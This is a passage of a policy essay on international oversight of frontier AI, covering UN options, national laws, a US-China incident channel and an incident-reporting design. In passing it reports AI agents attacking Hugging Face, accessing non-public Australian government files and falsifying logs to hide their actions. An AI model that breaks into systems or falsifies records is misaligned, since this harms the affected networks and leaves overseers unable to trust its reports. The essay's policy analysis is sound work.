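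Any general resolution on frontier AI therefore faces at least one veto, and probably two. A narrow resolution has better prospects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Council that states begin with agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Council could order all states to make their developers test for this danger, and could require the states to report how they enforce the rule. National parliaments would still make the laws, as Kratsios wants, but the Council would tell them what to enact, which he does not want.

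Under Security Council resolution 1540, states must already outlaw helping non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control technology on national export lists that could be used to make them. The 1540 committee could ask each government how it prevents AI models from giving that help, and might not need a new resolution to do so. This would be a modest reading of an existing duty, much like the one open to the chemical weapons organization. But the committee decides by consensus, so any of its 15 members could block the question.

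The table compares the two new bodies with what the Council could gain by legislating on AI as it did in 2004.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue | A Council resolution modelled on 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obtaining non-public information** | None; relies on what others disclose | None | Partial; states could have to collect it and report |
| **Setting standards** | Weak; evidence without recommendations | Weak; a co-chairs' summary | Strong in law, probably broad in wording |
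| **Checking claims independently** | Weak; reviews published evidence | None | Weak; experts review laws, not models |
| **Attaching consequences to failure** | None | None | Possible, but subject to veto |
| **Responding to incidents** | Weak; analysis afterwards | None | Partial, if states had to report incidents |

In principle, the Council could go beyond the right-hand column and order states to admit inspectors to data centres, as it ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors in 1991. But Iraq had just lost a war and, unlike the Council's permanent members, had no veto.

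### The proposals of autumn 2026

The September session of the General Assembly produced many ideas for going further. Regroup Playbook lists most of them by sponsor. Some would add to existing arrangements, while others would require a new treaty.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Route |
|---|---|---|
| **Global principles** | United Kingdom | Addition |
| **Risk management framework with independent oversight** | Guterres | Addition, unless the oversight is to be compulsory |
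| **Common standards, shared incident reports and perhaps a new institution** | Finland, Norway and others | Additions first; the institution would probably need a treaty |
| **Mandatory testing and incident reporting** | Germany, Singapore | National laws, a Council order or a treaty |
| **Framework convention on AI safeguards** | Singapore | New treaty, with work for existing agencies |
| **UN convention** | Türkiye | New treaty |
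| **Instrument on autonomous weapons** | Austria | Probably a new treaty, for weapons only |

The proposal with the most support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September. They ask developers for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and also to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

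The call asks states only to explore an institution, so governments can sign it whether or not they want a treaty. Twenty-two leaders signed it at the launch, and more than 30 countries now back it. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The call also does not define the thresholds, which governments would find hardest to agree on.

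Singapore's proposal is more concrete. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Singapore's foreign minister looked to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. He would start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. A framework convention is a treaty designed for layering, because it usually contains general duties and members add detailed protocols later. It would also deal with the legal limits on UN agencies, if the IAEA's members agreed to the extra work. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations.

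That same day, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026; The Brussels Times also reports the speech). Members could add a framework of principles by resolution, as they added the panel. Independent oversight is harder to add; to give the panel that job, members would have to lift the ban on prescriptions and find a way for panelists to see evidence that developers have not published.

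### The calendar to 2028

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so he will not be there to enforce the deadline. The next scheduled events are also unlikely to produce oversight on their own. On 15 December, the General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, its purpose is to build political support for the next Dialogue. Such informal meetings are for discussion and do not adopt resolutions.

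A separate, formal vote is also due in December and will show how divided members are. In late November, a General Assembly committee split over a modest Russian draft in support of the panel and the Dialogue, approving it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports 42, and lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The United States and the European Union both objected. The EU had welcomed the panel's appointment in February, so it presumably objected to this draft or its sponsor more than to the panel.

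The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a little more to do than the first, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures* reports that the panel's findings on agents should feed into the meeting. The results then go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies, in the session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that members could use the review to give them "more teeth". Guterres's year ends a few weeks into that session, so the review is the obvious place to adopt his framework, though members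 can propose a new resolution at any time.

### Is the UN the right place?

Supporters of a UN role point first to its broad membership. Many countries are left out of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, but they will still run hospitals and power grids on models that others build. An incident-reporting system that excluded them would miss attacks and accidents in the places least able to handle them. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should leave to national governments whatever they can do themselves and concentrate on cross-border work, such as monitoring AI incidents.

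Incident reporting needs less agreement than a safety standard does, because governments can share a definition and a form while disagreeing about almost everything else. That matters in a body open to everyone, which is usually said to move slowly and agree on little, and the November vote supports that view. Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both asked the Council for common reporting, which is some evidence that the idea is not controversial among people who know the technology.

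A more damaging criticism is that the UN has no access to the developers. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, says that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Oweke adds that companies have called for international action on safety but did not participate meaningfully when the UN discussed AI. Three company leaders did address the Council a few days later, and staff from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others sit on a commission that the International Telecommunication Union launched in July. Neither the speeches nor the commission gives anyone the right to see an unreleased model. The better reply is that the UN does not need direct access if national governments have it and must report what they learn, which is how resolution 1540 works. The UN would still depend on the countries where the developers are.

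For now, that mostly means the United States, whose president told the General Assembly that he "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. The Assembly can act without American consent, as it did when it appointed the panel, but it cannot compel an American company to disclose anything. American opposition may not be permanent. The United States sponsored the UN's first resolution on AI, and in September it agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents. Kratsios also left a small opening in his remarks to the Council. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that the UN should share best practices that help countries build domestic capacity. Supporters of a common incident report could plausibly present it as a way to do that.

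## What would give these functions force, and whether they could come in time

The United Nations has no direct authority over companies, so it has to work through governments. In the Global Digital Compact, for example, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but, as Chesterman points out, only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

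### Who can cut off access

Chesterman identifies four chokepoints in frontier AI: computing power, cloud services, model development, and deployment. A few firms in a small number of countries control all four, so the governments of those countries can apply pressure that no forum can.

In June 2026, the United States directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

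A forum could benefit from this power only if the host government chose to use it for the forum's purposes, and governments change their policies. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on some advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

Countries without frontier developers have less to withhold, but they can still decide which models companies may sell to their citizens and which models their ministries buy.

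### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A forum's standard can bind a developer if someone with power over the developer refers to it. A legislature might require companies to follow the standard, or presume that those following it comply with the law. If the statute names a dated edition, the rule will drift as the technology changes. If it refers to whatever edition is latest, the forum's members can in effect change national law without a vote in parliament, which legislatures and courts may resist.

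Procurement can have a similar effect without a new law. Many Pentagon contracts require suppliers to follow a NIST security standard and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. NIST could not impose either duty itself. A health ministry could likewise buy only models that an evaluator had tested using methods from the network of AI institutes. A developer could refuse the contract, so this works best when the buyer is large or several governments set the same condition.

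Market access is the strongest of these connections, because a developer that fails to meet the standard loses private customers as well as public ones. It is also the most likely to provoke retaliation from the developer's home government.

### The hooks that already exist

Several laws and promises could already give a forum's work some force, though they differ greatly in how much.

| | What it requires | Whom it reaches | Link to international standards |
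|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Indirect, through European standards and a code of practice |
| **California's 2025 frontier AI law** | A public safety framework and reports of critical incidents | Large frontier developers | Developers must describe how they incorporate international standards |
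| **Newer state audit laws** | Safety audits in Illinois; a process for validating auditors in California | AI developers and their auditors | Depends on the audit criteria that regulators accept |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The six companies that signed | The companies set the standards together |
| **Evaluator pledges** | Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Left to the companies |

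The EU AI Act has by far the most force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

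International standards affect this system indirectly. Only European harmonised standards give a company a presumption of compliance, but European standards bodies often adopt ISO and IEC texts. The Commission's AI Office must also take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes of practice, so the next code could cite the network's testing guidance.

California's 2025 law mentions international standards but only requires developers to explain their approach to them. Developers must then follow their own published frameworks or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. Illinois's audits may prove more useful, because an audit law gives force to whatever criteria the auditors apply, and a regulator could choose criteria that evaluators in other countries already use.

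The White House accord is much weaker. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document that six companies signed on 29 September. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles.

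The accord now at least has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

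The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated false statements in privacy policies as deceptive, and it could try the same argument against a company that breaks a public promise. Crowell & Moring note that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies might be safer adopting a standard from a public forum than one they had negotiated among themselves.

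The evaluator pledges could provide better access than any voluntary arrangement so far. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei proposed giving the evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could let them see unreleased models and internal records of accidents. But the companies can withdraw their pledges, and the value of the pledges depends heavily on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without company approval.

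### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Almost all frontier developers outside the United States are Chinese, so none of the American measures that could give these functions force applies to them. The main connection between the two governments is a channel for AI incidents that they agreed to create in September.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at the White House a few days later, along with a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The Greek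 technology outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not settle which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

On 10 November, Bessent added that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough was announced, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Afterwards, Bessent emphasized a military agreement that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The next opportunity to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

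### Does the United States need anyone else?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before these events, Leicht argues that the United States has little to gain from international agreement on AI. Americans could use their own state and federal institutions to change how companies develop or deploy it. The country also has no regulatory standard that it wants others to adopt, and most of what it does want from them, such as manufacturing or help with export controls, has little to do with AI safety. Verification would also be risky, because inspectors might learn secrets about models that both great powers guard closely.

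He therefore expects only narrow agreements, made in reaction to events that suddenly align leaders' interests. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford an arms race, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

Events since July 2026 support his prediction about the form of agreements. The US-China channel came roughly ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is bilateral, covers only incidents and does not address the countries' main dispute. Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, as Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing Fox News.

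But Leicht's account of American incentives now looks too strong. He wrote that the United States did not want other countries to do more on anything related to AI, yet it has since asked China for an alert system. No American agency can order a Chinese company to disclose that its agent has broken into an American network, so Washington needs Beijing to pass that information on. Foreign victims can also have useful evidence. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. The portal's operators would have records of the intrusion that OpenAI might not.

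The United States therefore has a reason to exchange information about incidents, but much less reason to let foreigners inspect its companies or decide when those companies may release a model.

### A path for incident reporting

Incident reporting is therefore the most promising function to work through in full. Governments that wanted developers everywhere to report serious accidents, and wanted the reports to have consequences, could build such a system in five steps without a new treaty.

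| Step | Route | Who could block it | Evidence that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared voluntary format** | Layering at the OECD or the network | Any OECD member; companies could also ignore it | Several companies file reports with the same fields |
| **Legal duty in one large market** | Conversion of the EU's existing reporting duty | The Commission, by not adopting the format, or a court | Commission guidance names the format, and reports arrive |
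| **Exchange between governments** | Layering, through agreements on confidentiality | Either government in each pair | An alert reaches another government before the news breaks |
| **Independent checking** | Conversion of existing audit and evaluation powers | Developers, where access is voluntary | A checker finds a missing or false report |
| **Consequence** | Outside enforcement | Regulators or buyers that fear retaliation | A fine, a lost contract or a delayed release |

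The first step is well under way. In February 2025, the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. A useful form for incidents involving agents would also record which credentials and tools the agent had, whether it left its test environment, and who else was running the same model. If one OECD member objected to these additions, a group of AI institutes could publish them separately.

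The second step relies on the AI Act's existing duty to report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission could accept the international format for these reports without amending the Act.

However, the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, and the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. The Commission could argue that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life cycle, including tests before release, but a company could contest that reading in court and might win. Without the broader reading, the system could fail to cover the accidents that created demand for it.

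California law offers a fallback. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state must also publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year, which would show whether companies are reporting anything. But the law defines these incidents fairly narrowly.

For the third step, the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. China and the United States are further from this step. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report. They would then have to agree on when to alert each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

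The threshold would matter a lot. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If governments applied Triolo's trigger beyond the two countries, it would cover the intrusion in Australia. Chan's might not, since an Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. A low threshold gives governments warning of failures before they cause harm, but it means more reports and more secrets to protect.

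Independent checking is harder because the evidence may be unreliable. During the Hugging Face attack, nearly 700 agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. An auditor would therefore need records that the agents could not alter, as well as access to the engineers who ran the test. Outside scrutiny has a precedent in METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, which published an independent investigation of the attack in August 2026. Embedded evaluators could do this work routinely at companies that admit them, and if a company refuses, the Commission could appoint experts to examine its model. According to Biometric Update, the researcher Federico Fusco proposes requiring embedded evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep confidential any details that could help attackers.

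Developers should face consequences for failing to report an accident, not for having one. If every honest report led to a fine, they would have a strong reason to define accidents so narrowly that they had none to report. The EU can already fine a developer that breaches its reporting duty, and other governments could make prompt reporting a condition of their contracts.

The forum would only maintain the format and perhaps circulate the alerts, while the EU would supply most of the force. If the Commission decided not to confront American companies, the first and third steps could still go ahead, but developers could stay silent with few consequences.

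### How long such changes have taken

An open route may still be too slow. For each earlier case, the table shows the time in calendar years from a plausible trigger.

| | Trigger | First change | Working function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | 1992: ICAO's Assembly notes weak safety oversight | 1996: voluntary assessments (4 years) | 1999: compulsory audits (7 years) |
| **Finance** | 1989: governments found the FATF to fight money laundering | 1990: forty recommendations (1 year) | 2000: first public list (11 years) |
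| **Nuclear** | 1991: inspectors discover Iraq's secret programme | 1992: wider reading of existing agreements (1 year) | 1997: first Additional Protocols in force (6 years) |
| **Chemical** | 2017: the joint investigation in Syria lapses | 2018: members grant the power to assign blame (1 year) | 2020: first findings (3 years) |

These figures depend a good deal on which event is treated as the trigger. The chemical case took seven years if counted from the large sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, and the aviation case took four if counted from the complaints of 1995. All four cases also succeeded, so the figures leave out attempts that never produced a function.

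New treaties tend to be slower still. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, whereas the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect slow progress when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, or when states and companies differ greatly in what they know about it, and both are true of AI.

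For comparison, METR measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. Others, including the UK AI Security Institute, have since estimated a doubling time close to four months. The next table shows how much longer the tasks would become at each rate.

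| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| **89 days** | 17 times longer | About 1,200 times longer |
| **4 months** | 8 times longer | About 180 times longer |
| **196 days** | 3.6 times longer | About 25 times longer |

The right-hand column is too uncertain to serve as a forecast, because METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that point. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can work for longer is not proportionally more dangerous. Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Still, the chemical inspectorate published its first findings roughly two and a half years after losing its partner investigation, and even the slowest rate implies a very different technology by the end of that time.

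Delay damages some functions more than others. A list of dangerous capabilities or a compute threshold may be out of date before regulators start to apply it. A duty to report when an agent escapes its test environment, or an evaluator's right to see unreleased models, would still make sense when models are much more capable. Governments that expect to be slow therefore have good reason to secure information and access first, and to leave technical limits to a body that can revise them quickly.

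### Does it take a crisis?

Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments may do little about a danger that grows slowly, even when scientists largely agree about it, as with climate change. He sees even less consensus on AI than on climate change.

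His examples are mostly of new institutions, and smaller changes seem to need less of a shock. ICAO's audits followed a set of poor assessments, not a catastrophe. But the other cases give his argument considerable support. The IAEA reinterpreted its powers after discovering a secret weapons programme, the FATF took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 2001, and the OPCW gained its new power after years of chemical attacks. An AI forum seems unlikely to acquire intrusive powers without a crisis.

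Existing bodies can shorten the response. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalize terrorist financing, using duties that governments had already written into a treaty. Chesterman himself gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of swift action. States adopted it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, by adding it to a framework convention they had already negotiated. But this speed had a drawback. Cihon and colleagues note that the protocol encouraged substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this.

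The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to produce an accord, a diplomatic channel and many speeches, but not a binding international rule. For such periods, Leicht advises having narrow proposals ready that leaders can adopt separately and at short notice. An incident-reporting form that several regulators had already tried would suit that purpose better than a draft charter for a new agency.

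### Could weak additions make things worse?

A weak programme may also do harm by making governments feel they have dealt with the problem. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution that survives but is ineffective can become a "blockade" against better efforts. The White House accord could have this effect if officials cite its auditors as a reason not to legislate, especially since nobody outside the company has to see an auditor's report.

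But weak additions can also create pressure for stronger ones. ICAO's voluntary assessments did this because they measured every country against the same standards. The first Hiroshima reports were too hard to compare to have that effect. A voluntary AI programme is more likely to lead to stronger oversight if it produces comparable results and someone outside the companies sees them.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that early choices about AI institutions will constrain later ones. Nobody can forecast which rules AI will need, and institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up. A body that starts with a narrow membership or few technical staff may keep those limitations for decades. Stix adds that building a new institution may sometimes be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, which uses up political goodwill.

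That is a fair objection to preferring existing forums on principle, but new bodies face the same risk of lock-in, and the Global Partnership on AI shows that they can be short of money and purpose from the start. Stix also observes that governments faced with an unexpected change often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because this is faster than developing new ones. If so, today's minor additions matter more than they seem to, since they may be all that governments have in an emergency.

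The danger of lock-in is greatest for a single central body, because a poor choice in one of several forums need not bind the others. Cihon and colleagues suggest ways to keep any institution adaptable, including regular renegotiation, expansion in separate modules, and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless members renew it. Governments could apply a sunset clause to the incident format so that it expired, for example, after two years. They would then have to decide which questions had produced useful warnings before renewing it.
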